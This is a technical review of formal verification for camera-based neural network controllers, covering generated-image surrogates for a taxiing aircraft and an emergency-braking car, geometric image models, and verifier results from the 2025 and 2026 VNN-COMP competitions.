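The team obtained both guarantees. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. In the inconclusive cells, the aircraft is near an edge and points outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. For starting headings within 10°, the forward calculation settled after 16 seconds on a small region around the centreline (a later study of the same system gives 20 seconds). The starting region for that result includes the runway's edge, so some aircraft may leave the runway briefly before returning.

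These proofs allow the latent variables to take new values at every step. They therefore cover every order in which the generated images could appear, including the one that misleads the controller most. But they don't cover the pixel changes from the stress test, which the generator doesn't draw. The aircraft can be provably safe with every generated image and still leave the taxiway after changes of 0.028 per pixel. (The two studies also used different steering formulas, so they did not test exactly the same loop.)

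### How well the generated images cover the real ones

To measure how closely the generator matches the camera, the team took each training image o, with its state s, and had a verifier find the closest image G(z, s) that the generator could draw for any latent values z:

distance = min over z of ‖o − G(z, s)‖₂

Recall is the share of training images whose distance is below a chosen limit. The team compared generators over the whole range of limits. The generator with mode collapse did clearly worse, and its worst case lacked large parts of a centreline dash. The worst case for the generator used in the proof was an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, close to the boundary of the training range.

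This is a sensible way to choose between two generators, but it doesn't show that either is good enough. A distance of 1 could mean one pixel being white instead of black, or a difference of 0.088 in all 128 pixels, which is about 23 grey levels. The pattern that drove the aircraft off the taxiway in the stress test changed each pixel by at most 0.028, so the altered image was at most 0.028 × √128 = 0.32 from the original. A real image could therefore be close to a generated one by this measure and still differ from it in a way that misleads the controller. The measure also uses the generator's training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers another stretch of runway or another time of day.

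An image can be close to the set of images the generator produces without being in it, and the proof covers a drive only if every frame is in that set. If the generator covered 99% of images and the gaps fell at random, a run of 40 frames would be fully covered only 67% of the time.

The team also changed the set of images after a first attempt at the proof. Near the limits of the latent range, the generator often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the latent square. They report that recall barely fell. The cut is reasonable if no camera would produce the artefacts, since a controller shouldn't fail a proof because of images it would never receive. But it also shows how much the guarantee depends on the analyst's choice of range.

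### Why faster control is harder to verify

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) examines what happens when the controller acts more than once a second. Frequent corrections normally make a vehicle steer better, but in the proof they made the results worse.

| Steering updates per second | Share of cells verified as safe |
|---|---|
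| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The aircraft is no less safe at 100 updates a second, but the analysis is less precise because it rounds outwards to whole cells at every step, and these errors accumulate. Suppose the aircraft points 2° away from the centreline. In a hundredth of a second it moves 1.7 millimetres sideways. The cell's contents then overlap the next cell, so the analysis counts all of that cell as reachable, including its far side 17 centimetres away. After 100 such steps, the aircraft has moved 17 centimetres sideways, but the analysis allows for 17 metres.

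The analysis loses the controller's corrections in the same way. A steering angle of −5.9° turns the aircraft by 0.06° in one step, much less than the height of a cell. The new range of headings still overlaps the old cell, so the analysis cannot rule out that the aircraft keeps pointing outwards forever. With one-second steps, the same steering angle moves the heading by about 12 cells, and the rounding matters much less. Other researchers have reduced the error by calculating several steps together.

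For the last row of the table, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues modelled a controller that adjusts the steering continuously. In and around each cell, they replaced the joined network with a linear formula plus a margin of error:

φ = a₁ p + a₂ θ + b ± U

An existing program for differential equations could then follow the aircraft through a whole time step while the steering changed, so the analysis had to round less often. The aircraft can drift out of its cell during a step, and the formula for that cell might not hold outside it. The analysis therefore fitted each formula to a larger region, found by simulation, and enlarged the region further if the calculated motion left it.

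The 84% depends on the margin U being wide enough, which the researchers could not prove. They ran two leading verifiers, which returned no answer for about 80% of the cells, even though one of them had up to 12 hours per query. Among the rest, most margins were wide enough, but a few were about 5% too narrow. When the researchers widened all margins by 10%, 83% of the cells still came out as safe. The result is therefore plausible, but unproven for most cells. They suspect that the verifiers often failed because each query compared the output with a formula in the inputs, whereas the tools are designed to check the output against fixed limits.

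The continuous case also describes a different controller, so it doesn't show what an aircraft with one update per second does between updates. For that aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues recalculated the original result with the differential equations instead of short fixed steps and got similar reachable sets.

### Images from the geometry of a known scene

Training a generator is unnecessary if the scene is fully known, because computer graphics does have a formula for the image. For a camera at sideways position x, a point at position x₀ and distance D ahead appears in pixel column

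⌊ l × (x₀ − x) / (w × D) ⌋

where l is the focal length, w the width of one pixel on the sensor, and the brackets mean rounding down. Because of the rounding, the camera can move slightly without changing the image at all.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, based a proof on this fact. They call a set of camera positions that produce identical images an image-invariant region. The network must give the same command throughout such a region, so running it once covers every position there. The method doesn't analyze the network's weights, so the network can be a black box of any size.

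The test vehicle was a simulated drone with images of 49 by 49 pixels and three possible commands (left, straight on and right). It flew along a road with tree-like obstacles made of coloured triangles. The program splits the starting region into image-invariant regions, moves each one according to its command and checks the path for collisions. It repeats these steps on the resulting regions until every region has reached the target 9.5 metres away.

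The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. When this camera moves sideways, a corner of a triangle 10 metres away shifts into another pixel column after at most 15 centimetres. A scene with 100 such corners therefore has a boundary every 1.5 millimetres on average, and slightly more often in the vertical direction. A cube of starting positions with 1-centimetre sides already produces dozens of different images before the drone moves.

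Habeeb and colleagues did start from cubes of that size or smaller. In 18 combinations of scene and starting region, the basic method proved two safe, found a collision in seven and reached its 30-minute limit in the other nine. A second version groups the regions that lead to the same command and moves each group as one block. If a block hits something, the program traces the collision back to check that a real path leads there. This version settled all 18 cases, usually within half an hour, and proved 11 of them safe. In one complex scene, the researchers first had to shrink the starting cube to a quarter of its volume.

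The regions also helped to find rare collisions. In seven of nine test cases, simulations from random starting points found no collisions in 30 minutes, while a search that moved whole regions found between one and 12. In the other two cases, where collisions were common, the random simulations found more.

The assumptions are strict. Nothing in the scene moves, the camera always points the same way, and the drone is a point that makes some forward progress in every step.

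Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects to move separately. They say an earlier tool, NNLander-VeriF, derives exact limits on the image from a continuous range of camera positions, but only for one combination of rotation and shift. Their method divides the image into parts, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, and makes each part's rotation and shift depend on the system's state.

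The parts then have to go back into one picture. Each has a mask α that gives its share of every pixel, and with one part in front of a background,

pixel = α × (colour of the part) + (1 − α) × (colour of the background)

If the pole is black (0), the background is white (1), and the pole covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel over the permitted range of angles, the pixel's value lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The method writes these limits as linear formulas in the angle instead of fixed numbers. When the pole tips to the right, pixels on the right get darker and those on the left get lighter. Separate fixed ranges for each pixel would also allow pictures in which both sides are dark, and the linear formulas exclude many of those.

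Estornell and colleagues tested three standard control problems (a cart with a pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm) with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 input values, compared with the aircraft's 128. Calculating the limits for one such image took 4 to 26 seconds. The resulting reachable sets stayed useful for several steps, then became looser, most of all for the angle of the arm's second link. A taxiing aircraft needs far more steps, and these simulated scenes contain only a few simple shapes.

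Roads and runways contain at least some objects with exactly known shapes, because regulations fix the dimensions of signs and markings. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, used this to build a generator that needs no training. They calculated its weights from the camera's focal length and the corners of the sign. For any camera position and orientation (together called the pose), it outputs a black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels. They then trained a second network to recover the pose from the image and derived a limit on its error:

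error ≤ (δ + η) × (L₁ L₂ + 1) + ε

In this formula, δ is the largest distance between two poses with the same image, rather than a pixel budget, and ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses with spacing η, rather than an output change. L₁ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. For a road sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres away, the error limit was 50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 = 434 millimetres. For a small model of runway markings up to 4 metres away, it was 2.03 metres.

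These limits are wide mainly because the network makes large errors at some poses. On 20,000 test images of the sign, its median error was 57 millimetres, compared with 4 millimetres for the best conventional method. But the conventional method produced no usable estimate for 16% of the images, and its orientation errors reached 66° in others. The network produced an estimate for every image, and its orientation error never exceeded 12°.

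The argument also has a gap. A black-and-white pixel flips all at once when an edge crosses it, however slowly the camera moves, so no constant L₁ can limit the change. The researchers used a value of 1, which would mean that a movement of less than a millimetre could not flip a single pixel. Since any longer movement is a series of such short ones, the image could never change. An extra term for these jumps might repair the formula, but until then the limits are estimates. The large synthetic tests can't settle whether the limits hold, because their poses came from the same grid that had produced ε.

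### Shadows, dirt and altered pixels

The next table applies three ordinary disturbances to the four models of the camera, as the researchers tested them.

| Model of the camera | Shadow across the markings | Dirt on the lens | Faint pixel changes by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator (the taxiing aircraft) | only if the generator can draw it | no | no |
| Image-invariant regions (Habeeb and colleagues) | no | no | no |
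| Moving picture parts (Estornell and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| Calculated sign images (Santa Cruz and colleagues) | no, if it is large | if few pixels flip | if few pixels flip |

The last model does better because it allows for a limited number of wrong pixels. If 2,500 of the sign image's 307,200 pixels flip, the formula adds L₂ × √2,500 = 0.1651 × 50, or about 8 millimetres, to the error limit. The increase is the same whether the wrong pixels are scattered or form one patch. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large obstruction or a general change in the light exceeds this allowance. Their model also covers only single images and does not include a vehicle that acts on the estimates.

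A trained generator can leave out a normal view of the runway without anyone noticing. A geometric model avoids this weakness, but it is exact only for the simulated scene. Habeeb and colleagues cite a test-track experiment in which 93.3% of the drives that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

The paper on the aircraft proof lists combining generated images with pixel noise as future work. The obvious way is to let each of the generated image's 128 pixels change within a set limit. The joined network would then have 132 inputs instead of four, and splitting the input ranges would no longer be practical.

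Shadows might be easier to include, because the direction of the sun is a single number that could become a third latent variable. This would make the query for each cell harder but, unlike adding a state variable, would not increase the number of cells. The generator would need training images from every hour of the day, and a test of whether it draws shadows in the right places.

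## Emergency braking, where testing and proof divide the starting states

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented a surrogate camera that takes the height of the sun as an input. They built it for a task in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) had already made this task a benchmark for verifiers, using a trained generator like the one for the aircraft.

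The car's camera, simulated in CARLA, takes 20 images a second, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The greyscale version still has eight times as many pixel values as the aircraft's image, and the colour version has 24 times as many. One network estimates the distance d to the obstacle in metres. A second network combines this estimate with the car's true speed v, in metres per second, and issues a brake command u between 0 and 1. The car then moves according to

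next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The car therefore decelerates at 7.93 m/s² under full braking and at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off. A real car usually decelerates much less when coasting. The car crashes if d reaches zero before v does.

The car may start up to 60 metres away, travelling at up to 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The benchmark divides each range into 100 parts, which gives 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

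### Starts that physics alone decides

Many of these starts are hopeless. Under full braking the car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, or 25 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. The following arithmetic is in none of the studies. Adding up the stopping distance over all speeds from 0 to 30 gives

30³ / (3 × 15.86) = 567

out of a total area of 60 × 30 = 1,800, or 31.5%. The simulated car travels slightly further because its speed changes only every 0.05 seconds, which raises the share to 32%. No controller could prevent a crash from these starts. A cell counts as unsafe if even one start in it leads to a crash, so about 3,320 of the 10,000 cells are unsafe for this reason.

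At the other extreme, a car that never brakes stops after v²/5.06 metres. From 10 metres per second that is about 20 metres, so a car that starts at that speed from 30 metres away is safe whatever the networks do. By the same calculation, about 3,775 cells are safe without braking. Only the remaining 2,900 or so cells test whether the networks brake in time.

### Bounding several steps at once

The proof for the taxiing aircraft was imprecise because it paired extreme states with extreme commands and rounded outwards to whole cells after every step.

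To reduce the first error, Cai and colleagues attached the equations of motion to the joined network as a final layer, a method they call composition. Suppose the speed lies between 10.0 and 10.3, and the brake command rises from 0.4 at the lower speed to 0.5 at the higher one. Treating speed and command separately pairs the slowest car with the strongest braking and the fastest car with the weakest, which gives a range of 9.74 to 10.07 for the next speed. Composition keeps the link between speed and command, which narrows the range to 9.77 to 10.04.

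To reduce the second error, they unrolled the whole loop, chaining several copies of it into one large network so that the verifier directly bounds the state after two or three steps. The analysis then rounds to cells only once per chain, but it still has to check the steps in between for crashes. Each extra step adds a generator, a controller and four latent variables to the network.

The two changes shrank the region in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240. But the two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for one step.

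For the braking car, Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found crashes in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the others safe. One-step analysis proved none of them safe, two-step analysis proved 384, and three-step analysis proved 2,669. That left 3,868 cells unresolved, and chains of more than three steps were too large for the verifier to handle in practice.

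The one-step analysis failed even for a barely moving car 60 metres away, because of the same rounding that made the aircraft's proof fail at 100 updates a second. Without braking, the car slows by only 0.13 metres per second in one step. A cell spans 0.3 metres per second, so the car can still be in the same row of cells afterwards. Over three steps, it slows by at least 0.38 metres per second and must drop by at least one row.

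As with the aircraft, a controller that issued commands less often was easier to verify. At 10 commands a second, 7.4% of the cells remained unresolved. At five a second, this fell to 3.5%, although simulations found slightly more crashes.

### One cell at a time

Akinwande and colleagues start with the test that takes the least computation. For each cell, their program simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values, using the generator in place of the camera. It rechecks any crash in more precise arithmetic and marks the cell as falsified if the crash still occurs. They then use several further analyses to try to prove the remaining cells safe.

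Forward analysis follows a cell step by step. Take a car 30.0 to 30.6 metres away at 15.0 to 15.3 metres per second, and suppose the verifier bounds the brake command between 0.4 and 0.6 for all images the generator can produce. After one step,

- the distance is between 29.24 and 29.85 metres,
- the speed is between 14.71 and 15.07 metres per second.

The program continues from this box instead of rounding it to whole cells. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. The calculation runs for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, just long enough for a car to coast to a stop from 30 metres per second. However, the range of speeds in the example has already grown from 0.30 to 0.36, and it can keep growing at every step.

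If the box becomes too large, the program adjusts the slopes of the straight lines that enclose the ReLUs. It can also divide the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller ones and analyse each separately. For three cells it needed 144 parts.

Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps, as Cai and colleagues did. Because it takes a lot of computation, the program tries it only on the remaining starting states.

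Backward analysis works back from the crash to find the states that can lead to it, as the aircraft's proof worked back from the runway's edges. If the forward calculation reaches a step where none of the possible states can lead to a crash, the later steps don't need checking. For example, a car at least 20 metres away and travelling at no more than 9.9 metres per second will stop in time even if it never brakes. Once the forward bounds show that the car is within those limits, later images cannot lead to a crash.

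The next table shows which analysis determined the result for each cell. The colour version uses the new surrogate camera, and the greyscale version uses the original generator.

| Analysis | Greyscale cells | Colour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling found a crash | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis proved safety | 2,208 | 305 |
| Adjusted slopes and smaller cells proved safety | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis proved safety | 3 | 0 |
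| Backward analysis proved safety | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

Every cell in the greyscale benchmark is therefore settled, with 6,536 verified and 3,464 falsified. This took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), about 880 of them for the last fifth of the cells. Akinwande and colleagues do not know why symbolic analysis contributed so little. They also do not claim that their bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the verification software, though they looked for discrepancies by comparing calculations at two levels of precision.

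### Which proofs depend on the brakes

Backward analysis settled 3,774 cells, almost exactly the number that the coasting formula gives. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the same researchers had applied the no-brakes argument to the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left open, and settled 1,105 of them. Together with the 2,669 cells already verified, that also makes 3,774.

All 2,669 of the original proofs at 20 commands a second therefore appear to concern cars that would have stopped without braking. The proofs are correct, but they would also hold for a controller that never braked. The method did better at 10 commands a second, where it verified 5,739 cells, nearly 2,000 more than the number in which the car would stop by coasting.

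Combining the physics with the greyscale results gives four groups of cells.

| Group | Cells |
|---|---|
| Some starts crash even under full braking | about 3,320 |
| Some starts crash, but full braking would have prevented it | about 145 |
| Proved safe, and the car may have to brake | 2,762 |
| Proved safe, and the car would stop without brakes | 3,774 |

The main advance is in the 2,762 cells where the proof has to show that the networks brake hard and early enough. Earlier attempts had verified hardly any of these. *Closing the Loop* used 120 GPU-hours on the open cells and settled only 11 beyond those that coasting explains.

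The second group reflects well on the controller. Its 145 cells correspond to an average of about 0.9 metres of extra stopping distance compared with full braking, across the 100 rows of speeds. This figure applies to the greyscale system on road images produced by the generator with every latent variable between −0.01 and 0.01.

That range is very narrow. Cai and colleagues list the generator's training latents as standard normal, so about a third of them lie outside ±1. Four latents drawn at random would all fall within ±0.01 only about once in 250 million draws. The proof therefore covers a tiny part of the variation the generator learned. Since the latents have no stated meaning, nobody can say which weather or lighting that part represents.

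### A generator with a sun in it

The surrogate that Akinwande and colleagues trained is a stochastic world model. A world model is a network that learns to generate what an agent would observe in its environment, and this one is stochastic because several images are possible for the same state. A first layer turns the car's distance and speed into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 points, and three further stages double its resolution until it has 32 by 32. The latent variable z is the sun's height, from 0° to 90°. It enters near the end, where the network changes each channel h of the picture to

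(1 + γ(z)) × h + β(z)

Here γ and β are linear functions of z. If a low sun gives γ = −0.3 and β = 0.05, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.47. The formula uses the same γ and β for every point in a channel, so the shape of the scene still depends on the car's position. For the same reason, the model can probably fade a shadow in or out more easily than lengthen one.

The researchers trained the colour model on frames from 150 simulated drives and kept 50 other drives for testing. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters, and training took about 30 seconds. The next table compares the surrogates on images left out of the world models' training. Structural similarity measures how well local patterns in two images match, and equals 1 for identical images.

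| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Typical pixel error (0 to 1) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | generator used in the original proof | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing aircraft | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | original generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | original generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
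| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are better than the original generators in every case and much smaller for the braking task, but the braking comparison is not quite even. The test drives came from the same recordings as the world model's training drives, and the colour model also received the height of the sun in each frame as an input. The original generators had their latent variables set to zero, and their training data are unpublished.

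The remaining errors are also large. An error of 0.118 is about 30 of the 256 grey levels, whereas the attack on the taxiing aircraft needed a change of only seven levels per pixel. Blurred edges and missing detail may do less harm than a pattern chosen by an adversary, but neither measure in the table shows whether they change the brake command.

With this surrogate, Akinwande and colleagues settled over 80% of the colour benchmark in 550 GPU-hours. With the original colour generator, the problem had not fit in their processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. The program had tried only three of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and the researchers estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

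The 80% figure overstates how complete the result is. If the verified cells include all those that are safe without braking, only about 900 of the 4,677 proofs depend on the networks. In that case, nearly two thirds of the cells where braking decides the outcome remain unresolved.

The proofs cover a wide range of lighting. In them, the sun's height can change at every step, even from the horizon to the zenith within 0.05 seconds. This makes verification harder than necessary, but the proofs also hold for every drive on which the sun stays still.

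### A more accurate network is harder to verify

For the colour result, the researchers replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler convolutional one. The original uses attention layers, which weigh each part of an image against the others, and verifiers cannot yet bound these layers' outputs efficiently. To measure the effect of this limitation, the researchers allotted about 10 GPU-hours to each of three perception networks.

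| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 metres |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 metres |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 metres |

All three started with the same block of 100 cells, in which the car is 10.8 to 16.8 metres away and travelling at 8.7 to 11.7 metres per second. According to the stopping-distance formulas, every cell contains starting states from which the car has to brake, and full braking always stops it in time.

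The first two networks are about the same size and equally accurate, so the attention layers probably account for most of the difference between 120 and 55 cells. The largest network estimates distance more than twice as accurately, but each of its proofs took almost an hour, compared with about five minutes for the convolutional network. Choosing the easiest network to verify would therefore mean giving up accuracy that might matter on the road. The experiment covers one small part of the state space, and the times are approximate because several runs shared a processor.

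### One image per state

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning force the analyst to allow a far wider range of images than the camera would produce, which loosens every bound that follows.

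They also trained the surrogate differently. They covered small patches of each training image to find the pixels that most affected the controller, and gave errors in those pixels more weight. A second loss term penalised any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

In their own CARLA braking task, with 96-by-96-pixel images and 10 commands a second, the average error in the brake command was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a generator that had latent variables, it was 0.123. The calculated safety margins were also about a quarter as wide.

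A proof with one image per state is precise, but it covers no change in light or weather, as Akinwande and colleagues object. Also, because the surrogate's training involves the controller, a test engineer who changes the controller may have to train the surrogate again. Geng and colleagues found that if the penalty on command differences is too strong, the images get much worse while the commands stay accurate, so the surrogate fits the controller instead of the camera. The world model with the sun avoids this because its training uses only the images.

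Geng and colleagues also tested a problem with four variables: distance, speed, the strength of the brakes, and the car's deceleration without them. A uniform grid with 100 parts per variable would have 100 million cells, so their program splits cells only where needed. It simulates the two halves of a cell for each possible split and chooses the split for which the controller's commands differ most.

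More than half of the method's splits divided the two braking variables, which the camera cannot see but which affect its later images. After 800 seconds, 55.6% of the starting set was still unknown, compared with 61.0% for the next best method. The starting set was small, with distances of 6 to 8 metres and speeds of 6.0 to 6.4 metres per second.

### Checking steering without a drive

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a generator to answer a simpler question. Their method, SEVIN, trains an autoencoder, in which one network compresses each 80-by-64-pixel image to eight numbers and a second redraws the image from them. SEVIN marks out the region of these numbers that corresponds to, for example, right turns, and connects the second network to the steering network. A verifier then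 checks whether every point in the region produces a command to steer right.

Most checks took less than a second. Verifying the steering networks directly on pixel ranges took about 7 to 11 times as long. Both steering networks met all five requirements on clean images, but when brightness varied by up to 20%, one no longer kept its steering within the required range for one kind of turn.

The test is partly circular because, in the formal definition, the right-turn region comes from images for which the steering network already steers right. The proof therefore mainly covers the images in between, and it does not establish where the car goes. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the closed loop to future work, so their fast checks are not comparable with hours of computation for a whole braking manoeuvre.

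### From the generator to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the world models on simulated frames, so even a perfect match with those frames would show only that the models reproduce the simulator.

The crashes the program found, like the proofs, depend on generated images, so a start that fails with those images might be safe with the camera's own. A tester can check a failing start by running the original simulator once.

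For about 7,100 of the 10,000 greyscale cells, the equations of motion determine the outcome regardless of the surrogate. For the other 2,900, confidence in the outcome is based on average image errors. Geng and colleagues suggest measuring how far the real and surrogate vehicles diverge over many drives and using the measurements to derive a statistical limit, but they have not yet done so.

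## What verifiers could handle in 2026, and what stops them

The braking proofs used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and those for colour images used a perception network without attention layers. The yearly competition VNN-COMP shows how well verifiers handle other image networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, 13 programs competed on 30 benchmarks containing 553 networks and 3,618 tasks.

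### How the competition keeps score

Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Most benchmarks have a total limit of about six hours, so a benchmark with 200 tasks allows less than two minutes per task on average. The programs run on rented computers of equal cost, and ten of the 13 teams chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a program's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100, even if it didn't solve every task. On the traffic-sign benchmark, the program that scored 100 solved 36 of 45 tasks.

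The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. These totals are weak evidence of how well verifiers handle camera images, because almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.

A verifier loses points for a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of the network's outputs by running it on sampled inputs. Its developer describes the resulting claims of safety as "high-confidence but unsound", yet they earned full marks on two benchmarks.

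### Results on image networks

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight image benchmarks. "Inputs" is the number of values that can vary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous competition, which α,β-CROWN also won.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
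|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 43 counterexamples | 36 counterexamples |
| Reduced YOLO detector | – | 8,112 | 72 | 61 proofs | 66 proofs |
| CCTSDB traffic-sign detector | 100,000 | 2 | 39 | 11 proofs, 28 counterexamples | 11 proofs, 28 counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 proofs | 123 proofs |
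| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 17 proofs, 1 counterexample | 18 proofs |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 6 counterexamples | 6 counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 proofs, 29 counterexamples | 127 proofs, 33 counterexamples |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 proofs, 38 counterexamples | 139 proofs, 38 counterexamples |

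Small differences between the years prove little, because the tasks were not always the same. The program solved every VGG-16 task in both years but found a counterexample only in 2025, so at least one property must have changed. The gain on CIFAR-100, from 129 to 160 tasks, is large enough to suggest real progress. The other programs improved more clearly than the winner. Only two programs solved the whole CCTSDB benchmark in 2025, but four did in 2026.

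The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning that many of their weights and internal signals can only be −1 or +1, which saves memory and energy. The best of them classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but no verifier has proved any of its properties in either year, mainly because most of them are false. Each property combines one of nine photographs with a budget of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. The 2025 winner found counterexamples to all but two of the 45 properties, so at least seven of the nine photographs had a counterexample within a budget of one grey level.

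Binarised networks are also hard to verify. A binarised unit's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its input crosses zero. If the input could be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the verifier must allow for both outputs, a difference of 2. A ReLU's output varies by only 0.01 over the same input range.

The Collins Aerospace network has about as many inputs as a 640 by 640 pixel colour image has values. All six of its properties were false, so the benchmark shows that verifiers can find counterexamples for a network with this many inputs, but not that they can prove a property true.

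Two results from other programs call for caution. NNV settled 71 of the 72 YOLO tasks in 2025, more than the winner, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of these answers may not be proofs. In 2026, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while the next best program proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed properties for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

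### Why a large network can be easier than a small one

The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties unresolved and resolved all of VGG-16's. One reason is that some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The network's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The rest keep their clean-image values, so the verifier has nothing to bound there. Other VGG-16 properties allow all the pixels to change, but the benchmark's description omits the size of the allowed change.

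The size of the change also matters. In the MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor camera moves slightly and classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters must still recognise the object in view. The winning verifier settled 99 of the 100 tasks, but the examples given are rotations of 0.00025° and movements of 0.01 millimetres, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than a microsecond.

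With few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. Another benchmark uses the taxiing aircraft's joined generator and controller, which has four inputs. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had earlier found no answer for about 80% of their cells, but in 2026 nine programs solved all 60 tasks, with time limits averaging 15 minutes per task. The 60 tasks may be easier than the unresolved cells.

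The clearest evidence against counting parameters comes from ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose a ReLU's input v always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is simply v, and the verifier can treat it as exact. The following formula gives the same output:

v = 2 + max(0, v − 2) − max(0, 2 − v)

Both ReLUs in this version are unstable. At v = 2 the true output is 2, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to 2.5. Rewriting thousands of units this way would not change the network's outputs, but it could make a simple proof impossible.

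SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that tries a gradient attack and then bounds the network without splitting any neurons. It solved 43% of the ReluSplitter tasks, while the two strongest programs solved all of them.

### Too many cases and bounds that widen with depth

Splitting an unstable neuron tightens the bounds but can double the number of cases. Suppose a graphics processor can check 1,000 cases a second. It can check every combination of 16 unstable neurons in 100 seconds, but only 19 in 1,000 seconds. Extra computing power therefore helps little unless tight bounds eliminate most combinations early.

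The bounds get looser with depth. Suppose two values, x and y, are each uncertain by ±0.004, or about one grey level. One layer computes x + y and x − y. The next layer recovers x as half the sum of these results and y as half their difference. Interval arithmetic gives an uncertainty of ±0.008 for x + y and x − y, and then ±0.008 for x as well. The computed uncertainty in x has doubled, although x has not changed. After ten such pairs of layers, it has grown 1,024-fold, to about ±4.

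Linear bound propagation avoids the error in this example because it tracks how each value depends on x and y. But it loses precision at every unstable ReLU. For an input between −r and r, the triangle relaxation leaves a gap of up to r/2 between the lower and upper limits. These gaps widen the input ranges in the next layer, where more units become unstable and have larger gaps.

### Why attention is hard to bound

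An attention layer divides an image into patches and combines information from them using weights that depend on the image. Suppose it combines two patches with weights w and 1 − w, and both patches have the value 1. The output is w + (1 − w) = 1, whatever w is. If the verifier uses only the range of each weight, 0.3 to 0.7, it calculates an output between 0.6 and 1.4.

Better bounds can take into account that the weights add up to 1. But the patch values usually vary too, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers together, and the product is a curved function. A verifier can describe a ReLU exactly by splitting it at zero into two straight pieces, but the pieces of a curved function are still curved, so each split reduces the error without eliminating it.

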